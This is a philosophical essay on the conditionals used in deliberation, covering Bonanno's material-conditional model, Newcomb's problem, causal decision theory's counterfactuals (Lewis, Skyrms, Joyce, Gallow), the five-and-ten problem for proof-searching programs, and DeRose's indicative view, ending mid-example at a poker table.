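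This defense of the material conditional is stronger than it may seem. Under A1, an agent believes "if A, C" exactly when C is true at every accessible world where A is true. Ramsey's method of adding A to one's beliefs and checking whether C follows gives the same result. The worlds where A is false, which Bonanno calls "an innocuous appendage", make the conditional true but don't affect whether she believes it.

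That equivalence holds for outright belief but not for degrees of belief, as the example of the agent who was 99 percent sure showed. Bonanno therefore assigns probabilities only to environments, not to worlds, and so conditionals have no probabilities either. He expresses uncertainty in the consequent instead, as in "if I take this act, the probability of that outcome is such and such". He calculates that probability with an outcome function R, which returns the outcome of a given act in a given environment. The probability of outcome x under act a is the total probability of the environments e for which R(a, e) = x.

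For example, suppose smoking causes cancer in people with a certain gene and in nobody else, and nobody gets cancer without smoking. An agent who is 70 percent confident that she has the gene should believe that the probability of cancer is 0.7 if she smokes and 0 if she doesn't. Neither probability depends on how likely she is to smoke.

### The assumption that decides Newcomb's problem

Bonanno needs a second assumption, which he calls I, for "independence". If the agent thinks she might take one act in a given environment, she must also think she might take any other available act in that environment. For cases with probabilities, he strengthens this to I\*, which requires each environment to have the same probability whichever act she supposes she will take.

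In Newcomb's problem, the environment is the content of the opaque box. If the agent is certain that the predictor is infallible, only two worlds are accessible to her. In one, she takes only the opaque box and it contains $1,000,000, and in the other, she takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. This satisfies A1, since each act occurs in one of the worlds. She believes the material conditionals "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and "if I take both, I get $1,000". She should therefore take one box, by the same standard that made Bob rational.

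Assumption I forbids these beliefs. If she thinks she might take one box when the million is there, she must also think she might take both when it is there. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more in every environment she considers possible. With a 90 percent predictor, all four combinations of act and contents are possible, so her beliefs satisfy I. They violate I\*, because the million has a probability of 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. I\* requires a single probability q for both acts, so taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

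The material reading of "if" does not by itself settle Newcomb's problem. It supports two-boxing if the independence assumption is added and one-boxing otherwise. That assumption also rules out "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Bonanno defends Assumption I partly by arguing that it excludes the belief that the act causally determines the environment. But one-boxers believe only that if they take one box, the million will be there, and a material conditional has no causal content. An agent can accept it because she thinks the predictor is reliable. Assumption I therefore excludes many beliefs that involve no mistake about causes, and it needs further justification.

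Bonanno finds one in the idea of free choice. He follows the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who held that to regard a choice as free is to regard it as having no value as evidence. To show what goes wrong otherwise, Bonanno extends a story by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would rather stay alive. He reviews his life, concludes that he isn't a psychopath, and is inclined to press.

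A friend then tells Paul about a study in which every psychopath was sure of not being one, while only some of the other subjects were. Suppose that 1 percent of people are psychopaths and that 5 percent of the rest are as confident as Paul. If he treats his own confidence as evidence, the probability that he is a psychopath rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent, and he decides not to press the button. But the friend reads on and finds that every psychopath in the study pressed it when given the chance. Paul's decision not to press is now evidence that he isn't a psychopath, so he should press after all. Bonanno takes this circle as a strong sign that agents should not treat their own beliefs or acts as evidence when they deliberate.

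The story reveals a problem for some decisions, but not for Newcomb's problem, where the reasoning is not circular. An agent who treats her plan to take one box as evidence concludes that the million is probably there, and by the one-boxer's standard this is a reason to keep to the plan. One can accept that Paul's reasoning is defective and still think that an act can be evidence about a prediction.

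### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

A1 rests on the widespread view that people cannot deliberate about a choice if they already know what they will choose. The philosopher Carl Ginet thought it conceptually impossible to know a decision before making it. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

The economist Itzhak Gilboa wants to exclude people's beliefs about what they will choose, but only at the moment of choosing. To the objection that most people know they won't jump out of the window tomorrow, he answers that tomorrow's choice belongs, in effect, to a different agent.

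Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must treat each option as a serious possibility, meaning nothing she is certain of rules it out. A1 requires only this. The strong thesis is that she should not assign any probability to her taking an option. Bonanno relies on the strong thesis when he refuses to give worlds probabilities. The agent who is 99 percent sure that she will take both boxes satisfies the weak thesis but not the strong one.

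Levi uses a bet to argue for the strong thesis. Suppose an agent can choose *a* or *b* and prefers *a*. Someone offers her a bet that pays a fixed stake if she chooses *a*. She can guarantee a win by taking the bet and choosing *a*, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full stake. If her betting rate measures her credence, she must be certain that she will choose *a*. But then, by the weak thesis, *b* was never an option for her. The same would be true of every option she has reason to reject, so the principles of rational choice would never rule out any option.

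The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz criticized this argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*. As Levi quotes him, an agent who doubts that she will do *a* after paying for the bet may be wary of it, since being ready to bet and do *a* together doesn't imply being ready to take the bet alone. Levi replies that betting and doing *a* together is one of her options, and that she must believe she will carry out whichever option she chooses.

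Even if Levi is right about this, his argument shows only that betting rates are a poor measure of how likely an agent thinks she is to do something within her control. He grants that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. He also grants that credences about one's own options need not be incoherent, but claims that they are useless in deliberation.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that agents can have such credences and suggests several uses for them. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote many of his objections to the strong thesis. One is that the thesis implies that an agent may have a credence about her choice a day in advance, lose it when she starts to deliberate, and regain it when she decides, although she is supposed to change credences only in response to evidence. Another is that a gap in one credence leads to gaps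 in others. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether his wife will worry.

Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75 percent would be misleading, but she doesn't yet have a new one. They suggest that a deliberating agent is in a similar position about her own act. They also concede that the thesis is trivially false on a broad enough understanding of "credence", because Miss Marple may still keep a record of her old figure.

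The weak thesis seems plausible for people. Someone who nearly always orders coffee can still seriously consider ordering tea. The strong thesis is much harder to accept, because she also seems to have a high credence that she will order coffee. Liu and Price, in another paper, count James Joyce and Arif Ahmed among its critics, so its critics include both causal and evidential decision theorists. If they are right, the agent in Newcomb's problem does have credences of 0.999 and 0.991 in the two material conditionals, and Bonanno has to explain why she should ignore them. The obvious explanation is that these credences mostly measure how unlikely she is to take one box, and that is no reason for or against taking it. But this amounts to saying that credence in a material conditional is the wrong guide to action.

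### Whether the outcome function is a counterfactual in disguise

R gives an outcome for every act in every environment, including acts the agent does not take. At world α, Bob turns on the left tap and gets cold water, and R also specifies that the right tap would give hot water with the same plumbing. R can therefore be used to define a counterfactual, with "if the agent did a, x would happen" true at a world when R(a, e) = x, where e is that world's environment. This definition satisfies centering, because R returns the actual outcome when a is the actual act. It also selects a single outcome for each act. In Newcomb's problem, it matches the selection function that keeps the contents of the box fixed.

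Bonanno openly describes R as the objective causal link from act and environment to outcome, and he reports a reviewer's remark that one could read an ordinary decision table as a list of counterfactuals. He answers that he is concerned with how much conceptual apparatus a model of deliberation needs. Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories require a similarity ordering of worlds for each world and an accompanying modal logic, whereas the material conditional needs only sets of worlds and elementary logic. He compares his model to an elementary proof of a theorem that mathematicians had already proved with algebraic topology. He does not claim that agents have material conditionals in mind when they deliberate.

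The material conditional does simplify the sentences the agent believes, but whoever builds the model must still decide what R returns for acts that no one takes, and which facts belong to the environment. Those decisions settle most of what similarity between worlds was meant to settle. For example, if the environment in Newcomb's problem were defined as whether the predictor is right, instead of what is in the box, R would still return one outcome for each act and environment, but I\* would favor taking one box.

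Bonanno uses the material conditional only until the agent has chosen. Once Bob has decided on the left tap and is reaching for it, he no longer considers it possible that he will turn on the right one, so "if right, hot" is vacuously true in every situation he considers possible. Yet he would explain his choice by saying, "If I were to turn on the right tap, I would get cold water." Bonanno proposes that this sentence is true if and only if Bob believed the material conditional "if right, cold" while he was still deliberating.

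This explains why Bob can sensibly assert his conditional. It explains less convincingly when the conditional is true, since a plumber who knows the pipes would tell Bob that he is wrong. Bonanno accepts that Bob's conditional is "subjective" and could be false as an objective counterfactual. But an agent who wonders whether she chose well usually wants to know what would actually have happened if she had chosen differently.

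### A program that takes five dollars instead of ten

Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealized reasoning programs to understand what choosing involves, have found a case where vacuous truth leads to a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) describes a program that is given its own source code and the rule that it gets whatever amount it takes. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where both conditionals are material. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

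No such proof should exist, but given enough time the program finds one. Let P be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The program will then find the proof and take the $5.
2. In that case it gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
3. The program can prove all of this, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
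4. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system of this kind can prove that a sentence is true if provable, it can prove the sentence itself. So P is provable, and the program takes the $5.

The proof is correct. The conditional "if the program takes $10, it gets $0" is true only because the program doesn't take the $10. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, notes that a program avoids this trap if it only has to prove that the act it takes will reach a fixed goal, since the antecedent of that conditional is true. Programs that compare options fall into the trap because they also need a conditional about an act they will not take.

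The essay *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a program built to look for one arbitrary statement is no longer designed to maximize anything. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is lopsided, with $10 as its default. A program that accepted the first proof it found about both acts, starting with the shortest, would take the $10 in this simple case. But Vladimir Slepnev, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, points out that a genuine proof has to work through whatever computation determines the payoff, while a spurious proof can skip the part that computes the better act's payoff. If that part is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter.

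Bonanno's agent can't fall into this trap. By A1, there is a world accessible to her where she takes the $10, and by R, she is $10 richer there. But A1 is a condition on her beliefs, and an agent can fail to meet it through sound reasoning, as the program does. In Bonanno's model, an agent believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. If she also knew exactly how she makes decisions, and this determined her choice, she would know the choice too and so wouldn't satisfy A1.

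A little uncertainty about what she will do restores A1, but an agent may still choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent who almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. She considers both paths possible, but she keeps left because she expects the right path to go badly, since she would be insane if she took it. Assumption I\* would rule out this reasoning, because it requires damaged circuits to be equally likely on either path.

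Another remedy is to build the agent so that she sometimes acts at random, or takes a different act whenever she becomes too sure of what she will do. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* mentions a version for programs that search for proofs, called the "chicken rule". These devices make A1 true by design, but what an agent learns from a random act may not apply to a deliberate one. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might get away with a random theft that no interviewer could foresee, but be turned down if the interviewer could tell that she steals deliberately.

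Replacing the material conditional with Stalnaker's does not by itself solve the five-and-ten problem. The program's code logically determines its output, so outputting 10 is impossible. Stalnaker's selection function then returns the absurd world, and "if it took 10, it would get 0" is vacuously true again. R avoids this because it assigns an outcome to each act separately, whether or not the agent could perform that act. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone outside the problem supplies such a function, and an agent inside the problem cannot simply observe how outcomes depend on her acts.

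## The view that deliberation uses counterfactuals with the past held fixed

In 1972 Stalnaker sent Lewis a letter that proposed a way to handle Newcomb's problem. Stalnaker suggested weighting each outcome by the agent's credence in a counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper then developed the idea and made it public. Their formula is:

U(A) = the sum, over all possible outcomes O, of P(A > O) × V(O)

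Here P(A > O) is the agent's credence that O would come about if she did A, and V(O) is how much she values O. Evidential decision theory replaces P(A > O) in this sum with the conditional probability of O given A. Gibbard and Harper called the evidential sum an act's "value", since it measures how welcome the news of the act would be. They called their own sum the act's "utility", since it measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

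### Newcomb's problem with counterfactuals

Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice doesn't affect the contents, so if the million is there, she would get it by taking one box, and if it isn't, she would get nothing that way. Her options therefore score:

- One box: q × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. With a 90 percent predictor, the evidential figures were $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so the two theories lead to opposite choices.

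The value of q depends on what the agent expects herself to do. If she thinks the two acts equally likely, q is 0.5, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is almost certain that she will take both, q is about 0.1, and the values are about $100,000 and $101,000. Evidential decision theory also values taking both at $101,000, so for this agent the theories differ only about taking one box, the act she expects to decline. The counterfactual theory values it at about $100,000, because the opaque box is probably empty and her taking only that box would not change this. Evidential decision theory values it at $900,000, because people who take one box usually find the opaque box full.

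Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the step on which Gibbard and Harper's argument for taking both boxes depends. Gibbard and Harper count a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts when "if she did the first act, the state would obtain" and "if she did the second act, the state would obtain" are either both true or both false. If the presence of the million meets that condition, it has the same probability in both expected utility calculations, so taking both boxes comes out ahead by the extra $1,000.

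### The case for looking only at what one can affect

Causal decision theorists start from the idea that a choice should depend on what the agent can affect. An act can be a sign of something good without helping to cause it. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow quotes Lewis's complaint that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control.

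The complaint is easier to share in an example without a predictor. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the lecture notes that include the example of the student and her exam, discusses a story that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose an agent believes this story. Smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer subtracts 10, and she thinks cancer is 80 percent likely given that she smokes and 20 percent likely given that she doesn't. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not smoking has 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Evidential decision theory seems to tell her to give up something she enjoys, although she is sure that giving it up will not protect her. On the counterfactual formula, if *c* is her credence that she will get cancer, smoking is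 worth 1 − 10*c* and not smoking −10*c*, so she should smoke.

Defenders of evidential decision theory have a good reply to this example. If the gene works by causing a desire, the agent can notice the desire before she acts, and once she has taken it into account, she learns nothing more about her genes by lighting a cigarette. The two conditional probabilities are then equal, so evidential decision theory also lets her smoke. This reply is called the tickle defense, after the "tickle" that the gene is supposed to produce. Ellery Eells extended the approach to Newcomb's problem and argued that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes there too. If this works in general, the causal theorist's advice stands, but we may not need causal notions to reach it. But it can't work for an agent who has no inner sign of what the predictor saw.

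Another exercise in the same chapter is harder to explain away. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. She knows that if she sees the contents she will take both boxes, since evidential decision theory recommends doing so once she knows what is there. If the predictor is 90 percent reliable in this situation too, the evidential value of refusing to pay is $101,000, while that of paying and then taking one box is $900,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. By this standard, she should pay $100,000 to avoid learning a fact that bears directly on her decision. A committed one-boxer can accept this, since it follows from the same correlation that supports taking one box. But on the counterfactual theory the payment is a loss of $100,000, because it doesn't change what is in the box.

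### Why the counterfactuals must not backtrack

The formula supports two-boxing only if the counterfactuals hold the contents of the box fixed. If the agent, in supposing that she took one box, also supposed that the predictor had foreseen it, her credence in "if I took one box, I would get the million" would be 0.9. Her credence in getting the extra million by taking both would be 0.1, and the formula would give the evidential figures. Gallow notes that many people can hear a true reading of both "had you taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" and "had you taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two." The philosopher Terry Horgan based his case for taking one box on the first, backtracking reading.

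Allowing backtracking counterfactuals into the formula also gives the wrong results in everyday choices. *An argument against some causal decision theories* describes a person who would like to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining, and who can see that it is raining heavily. She should stay in. But since she sensibly walks only in dry weather, she might reason that if she went for a walk, it would have to be dry, and she would get the walk she wants. Someone who saw her leaving the house but couldn't see the sky could reasonably infer that it was dry, but it would be absurd for her to treat this inference as a reason to go out.

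Dorst argues that the backtracking reading is nevertheless hard to avoid in Newcomb's problem. If the agent trusts the predictor, it must be right in nearly all the nearby possible worlds, since otherwise she would have no reason to expect it to be right in her own. Worlds where she takes one box are surely nearby, so in the nearest of them the predictor foresees her choice and the million is in the box. Dorst calculates that when the predictor is right in every nearby world, Gibbard and Harper's own formula strongly favors taking one box.

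Causal theorists can reject the inference from what happens in most worlds to what happens in the nearest one. A predictor can be right in the great majority of worlds where people make this choice and still be wrong in the world that best preserves the facts up to the choice. That world is unusual because its past led the predictor to expect one act and the agent does another. Assuming that the predictor is right in every nearby world rules out nearby worlds of this kind, and a two-boxer has no reason to accept that assumption.

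Dorst's other objection is to the definition of causal independence. Suppose today is someone's only chance to visit the zoo. The statement "A year ago, she was one year away from going to the zoo" would be true if she went today and false if she didn't, yet her going wouldn't cause anything to happen last year. So the definition, taken literally, makes the past depend causally on her choice. But the statement is partly about today's visit, so causal theorists can set such cases aside by applying the definition only to states that are distinct from the act, such as the contents of a box.

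### Lewis's grounds for calling this the standard reading

A causal theorist who simply ruled out unwelcome counterfactuals could be accused of rigging the formula. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, argues that people hold the past fixed anyway, in conversations that have nothing to do with Newcomb's problem. He was typing as he wrote, and if he had been typing different words, different words would have been on the page the next day. But no answer about how the day before would have been different seems clearly true.

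He also looked at which facts people use when they reason from a supposition. Someone who supposes that she is acting differently now doesn't rely on everything she knows about the future, since some of it might no longer hold, but she relies on the past without hesitation. If she supposes that she is taking revenge for a wrong done to her last year, it is absurd to ask whether that wrong would have happened if she were taking revenge.

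Lewis discusses one of the exceptions, an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis found this persuasive for a moment. Then he asked whether Jim is losing anything by being too proud to ask. The natural answer is no, because Jack would only refuse him, and this answer again assumes that the quarrel happened. Lewis concluded that counterfactuals are vague, that people normally resolve the vagueness by keeping the past as it was, and that an argument like the one about Jim's pride can temporarily lead them to resolve it differently. The phrase "would have to have been" is often a sign that this has happened.

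The question about Jim's pride is a practical one about what he loses by not asking for help, and people answer it by holding the quarrel fixed. Their answers are better evidence for the causal theorist than general English usage is, because the question concerns a person's options.

Lewis also uses the standard reading to explain why people think of the future as open and the past as fixed. The future would go in different ways depending on what we did now, but the past would be the same whatever we did. He rejects the suggestion that the past seems fixed because we know more about it, since ignorance of history doesn't make history seem open. Similarly, an agent who can't see into the opaque box is uncertain about its contents, but her uncertainty doesn't make them open.

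### Which world is closest

To get these results from his theory of counterfactuals, Lewis had to say which similarities between worlds matter. Critics had objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is false on his theory, because a world where the signal fades in the wire is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis responded by comparing several worlds where Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the actual world, where Nixon does not press it, has deterministic laws, so any two worlds that obey those laws perfectly are exactly alike at all times or at none.

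In one of these worlds, everything matches the actual past until just before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, in a small violation of the actual laws, and the missiles go off. A world with no violation at all would have to differ from ours throughout the past. A world where another small violation stops the signal avoids the war, but it never matches ours exactly again, since fingerprints are left on the button and the click is on a tape. Removing every trace would take a vast number of violations of different kinds. The world where the missiles go off has to be the closest if the counterfactual is true, and Lewis read off the priorities that make it so:

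1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give approximate similarity little or no weight.

None of these mentions the direction of time. The asymmetry between past and future arises because one small violation is enough to make a world depart from ours, while returning to a perfect match takes an enormous one.

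In Newcomb's problem, the priorities hold the contents of the opaque box fixed. Suppose that the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. One candidate world matches hers exactly until just before the choice, when a few neurons fire differently and she takes only the opaque box, which is still empty. Another departs from hers the day before, so that she becomes a one-boxer and the predictor notices and puts the million in. Each world needs only a small violation of the laws, but the first matches hers perfectly for a day longer, so it is closer.

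Lewis did allow some change in the immediate past. If a match lying a foot from the box had been struck at noon, it would have moved toward the box shortly before noon. The standard reading therefore allows a short transition period before the act in which events may differ from what actually happened. A prediction made yesterday falls outside this period, but one made in the last instant before the agent acts might not.

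The philosopher Adam Elga doubts that Lewis's priorities really produce the asymmetry between past and future. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues from the physics of irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis fails to deliver it in many ordinary cases. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, offers an analysis that allows conditionals about earlier and later times side by side. Elga's objection damages Lewis's explanation of why the past is held fixed more than the practice of holding it fixed. Lewis himself described a simpler rule that builds the asymmetry in: keep the actual past until shortly before the act, put the act in, and let the actual laws run from there. He wanted something more general, which could also handle time travel and suppositions about no particular time, but he thought the simple rule worked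 well for ordinary cases. A decision theorist could use it for nearly every choice anyone faces. (Under deterministic laws, a further dispute arises over whether the laws or the distant past would have been different, and Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, offers a theory on which neither would.)

### How the agent comes to do what she would not do

Holding the past fixed raises a problem about the agent's own motives. *Why would you do that?*, an essay by a defender of causal decision theory, presents this problem as a dilemma. Someone who is afraid of heights decides to stay away from the edge of a cliff. To evaluate the option of going to the edge, she has to ask what would happen if she went. If her fear is held fixed, then in the relevant world a glitch in her brain sends her toward the edge against all her reasons. She would presumably turn around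 at once and see a doctor, which isn't the option she was considering.

If we instead let her motives vary, she isn't afraid in the relevant world. That world may well be better than the actual one, so on this theory she should go to the edge, even though walking there can't get rid of her fear.

A commenter on the essay suggests that when we suppose an act, we also assume, for instance, that the agent's beliefs and desires stay the same and that she acts for a reason she really has. The essay's author asks in reply what happens when she has no reason for the act. This shows that the instruction to "hold the past fixed" is incomplete.

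The choice between these two approaches matters in Newcomb's problem. If the agent's motives can differ as far back as yesterday, a predictor who studied them then would have seen different motives and put the million in the box. Two-boxers therefore have to hold her motives fixed at least until the prediction is made, and accept that she acts out of character in the world where she takes one box.

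### When no outcome is determinate

The formula also requires a fact about what each act would lead to. In Gallow's example, someone offers the agent a ticket for $100 that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Buying it would cost her either $99 or $100 overall. If there is a fact about how the coin would land and she doesn't know it, she gives each outcome a credence of 0.5, and buying the ticket is worth −$99.50. But suppose she thinks there is no such fact. Then she regards both "if I bought the ticket, I would lose $99" and "if I bought the ticket, I would lose $100" as untrue. Her credence in each is zero, so the formula gives 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0. Keeping her money is also worth zero, so the theory permits her to buy the ticket.

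Gallow calls the missing assumption counterfactual determinacy: for every available act A and every world, there is some outcome O such that A > O is true at that world. Conditional excluded middle doesn't guarantee this. On the supervaluationist compromise between Stalnaker and Lewis, "either she would lose $99 or she would lose $100" is true even though neither disjunct is, and the formula requires one of them to be true.

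Lewis, who rejected counterfactual determinacy, replaced the single outcomes with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis spells out in full which of the things that matter to the agent her present act would influence, and in what way. She works out how good an act would be if a given hypothesis K were true, and then averages over the hypotheses:

U(A) = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

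In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, that the box is full (credence q) and that it is empty (credence 1 − q), and the totals are the same as before. In the ticket case there is only one hypothesis, and it includes the counterfactual "if she bought the ticket, the chance of heads would be one half". Buying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −$99.50, and she should keep her money. Lewis thus dropped the assumption that there is a determinate outcome each option would have, but he still assumed that there are determinate chances.

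His formula can be undefined, because V(A and K) is an average over the worlds where A and K are both true, weighted by the agent's credences, and she may give that combination no credence. For example, an agent who is certain that the predictor is infallible gives no credence to taking one box and finding it empty. Lewis replied that a rational agent is never quite that certain. The original formula avoids this problem because the only credences it uses are in counterfactuals.

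Skyrms wanted to rely on counterfactuals as little as possible, because he found them ambiguous. He divided the world into factors outside the agent's influence and factors she may influence. She first calculates an act's expected utility for each full specification of the factors outside her influence, and then averages the results. Suppose she thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 40 cents. She can't influence the coin's bias. Buying the ticket is worth 40 cents on average if the bias favors heads and −20 cents if it favors tails. The overall average is 10 cents, so she should buy.

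Skyrms kept a role for counterfactuals, proposing that the probability of "if I did A, C would happen" is the chance the agent expects C to have, given the act and the factors outside her influence. Then "if I bought the ticket, the coin would land heads" has a probability of one half even if there is no fact about how it would land, and Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the right answer. As Gallow points out, Skyrms stipulates that his counterfactuals hold those factors fixed, whether or not counterfactuals in English always do. His proposal therefore doesn't rely on evidence from ordinary usage against backtracking, though it requires a prior understanding of influence.

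Howard Sobel and James Joyce used a more flexible form of imaging. Stalnaker's selection function moves all the credence in a world to a single world where the agent does A, but Sobel and Joyce let the credence spread over several such worlds. In the case of the fair coin, half the credence in each world where she declines the ticket goes to a world where she buys it and wins, and half to a world where she buys it and loses. She then averages the values of the worlds, weighted by their new credences, which again gives −$99.50. Sobel read the fractions as claims about what might happen if she bought the ticket, such as that the coin might, with a chance of one half, land heads.

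### When the versions agree

Gallow proves that these theories are equivalent under certain assumptions. If each act would lead to a determinate outcome, and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, all the theories reduce to Gibbard and Harper's formula. If only the chances are determinate, Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce still agree, provided that imaging spreads credence according to those chances and the agent has no special information about how chancy events will turn out. It also makes no difference if Skyrms's factors are more detailed than Lewis's hypotheses, because splitting a hypothesis into finer ones that assign the same chances doesn't change the average.

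The versions can give different values when the agent has special information. Imagine that a reliable oracle has told her that a fair coin will land heads, so that her credence in heads is 0.99 although the chance is 0.5. A ticket that costs 60 cents pays $1 on heads. Under Lewis's formula, which uses her credences within the dependency hypothesis, buying the ticket has an expected value of 39 cents. Under imaging by the chances alone, the expected value is −10 cents. Ordinary agents have no oracles, so for them the versions seldom differ in this way.

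Joyce thought that determinate chances can be missing in a much more familiar case. Suppose you had one more child than you will ever actually have. Joyce held that there is no determinate chance that she would grow up to be a dentist, because nothing in the actual facts makes any particular figure reasonable. Lewis also had misgivings about assuming that such chances always exist, but he put off the question until someone forced it on him.

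Joyce's theory still applies in cases where Lewis's does not, though it constrains the probabilities less. He required the probability of C after imaging on A to be at least the chance that the agent expects C would have, and at most 1 minus the chance she expects not-C would have. When the chances are determinate, these limits are equal, so only one probability is allowed. When there is no chance of the child's becoming a dentist and no chance of her not becoming one, the limits are 0 and 1, so any probability is allowed. Gallow describes one way to choose a probability, in which the agent takes as given everything that would definitely be true if she did A and uses her own credences about the rest. Parents who wonder whether another child would be healthy and happy could decide this way. But their figure would express their expectations about a child like that, and would not be an estimate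 of what their choice would bring about, because there would be no fact about that to estimate.

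## The view that deliberation uses indicative conditionals

DeRose argued in 2010 that the conditionals of deliberation are indicatives. People deciding what to do rarely use the "were" and "would" of Gibbard and Harper's formula. Someone wondering whether to hire a painter is likely to think "If the house is not painted, it will soon look quite shabby", and on DeRose's view this way of thinking needs no correction.

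DeRose also classes the obvious rival, "If the house were not to be painted, it would soon look quite shabby", as an indicative. According to *Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn 2020), DeRose thinks the "were" makes two differences. It lets the speaker convey that the antecedent is probably false, here that someone will probably paint the house. It also makes the sentence improper if the speaker has the wrong kind of grounds for it.

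DeRose's evidence for grouping the two forms together is that a speaker seems to contradict himself if he accepts one and rejects the other. For example, he might say that Eve will sin if he puts her in a certain situation, and then add that she wouldn't sin if he were to put her there. By contrast, one can consistently accept the Oswald indicative and reject the counterfactual.

DeRose's test for asserting an indicative is close to Ramsey's. A speaker may assert "if A, C" when adding A to her beliefs as a certainty would put her in a position to assert C. Suppose a detective knows only that either the butler or the gardener did it. She can say that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. But she can't say this if she believes that one of them did it only because she is sure it was the butler, since supposing him innocent takes away her reason for suspecting either man.

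### Sophie and the seminary

The test accepts some conditionals that are terrible guides to action. In DeRose's example, Sophie is choosing between going to seminary and joining the army. She knows that choosing seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that almost always kills people before 40. She can therefore accept that, very probably, if she goes to seminary, she will die before 40. But this gives her no reason to join the army, because her choice doesn't affect whether she has the condition.

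DeRose notes that Sophie supposes she goes to seminary, reasons back to her genes to explain that choice, and then reasons forward from her genes to an early death. He says that a conditional based on such backtracking is useless in deliberation, even if it is a perfectly good prediction. The homeowner doesn't backtrack, since he reasons only from the unpainted house to its later appearance. "Were" signals that a conditional doesn't rest on backtracking, so Sophie shouldn't say that she would die young if she were to go to seminary.

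This restriction concedes a lot to the causal theorist. In Newcomb's problem, "if I take only the opaque box, I will get the million" depends on the same kind of reasoning, back from the act to the prediction and forward to the money. DeRose's rule excludes this conditional, which is the one that persuades one-boxers. The rule also relies on causal order, so nobody can apply it without first deciding what causes what. DeRose still denies that this advice requires counterfactuals. He has a point, because Gibbard and Harper, who use counterfactuals, also had to exclude backtracking ones. On both views, the difference between good and bad conditionals depends on causal order and very little on the mood of the verb.

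DeRose's rule is also incomplete. Suppose Sophie thinks that the condition is 90 percent likely given that she goes to seminary and 10 percent likely given that she joins the army, and that she is equally likely to do either. Under the rule, she shouldn't act on the difference between these figures, but the rule doesn't specify what probability she should use instead. A causal theorist would tell her to use her overall credence of 50 percent for both options.

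### Two observers of a card game

DeRose's main evidence comes from a story by Gibbard. Sly Pete is playing poker against Mr. Stone and has to call or fold. An accomplice, Zack, has seen Stone's hand and signaled it to Pete. Another accomplice, Jack, has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is lower. Zack says, "If Pete calls, he will win," and Jack says, "If Pete calls, he will lose."

Four combinations of hand and act are possible. Zack doesn't know who has the better hand, but he knows that Pete knows this and wants to win. We assume that Jack knows nothing about the signal.

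| Pete's hand | What Pete does | Possible for all Zack knows | Possible for all Jack knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Calls and wins | Yes | No |
| Higher | Folds | No | No |
| Lower | Calls and loses | No | Yes |
| Lower | Folds | Yes | Yes |

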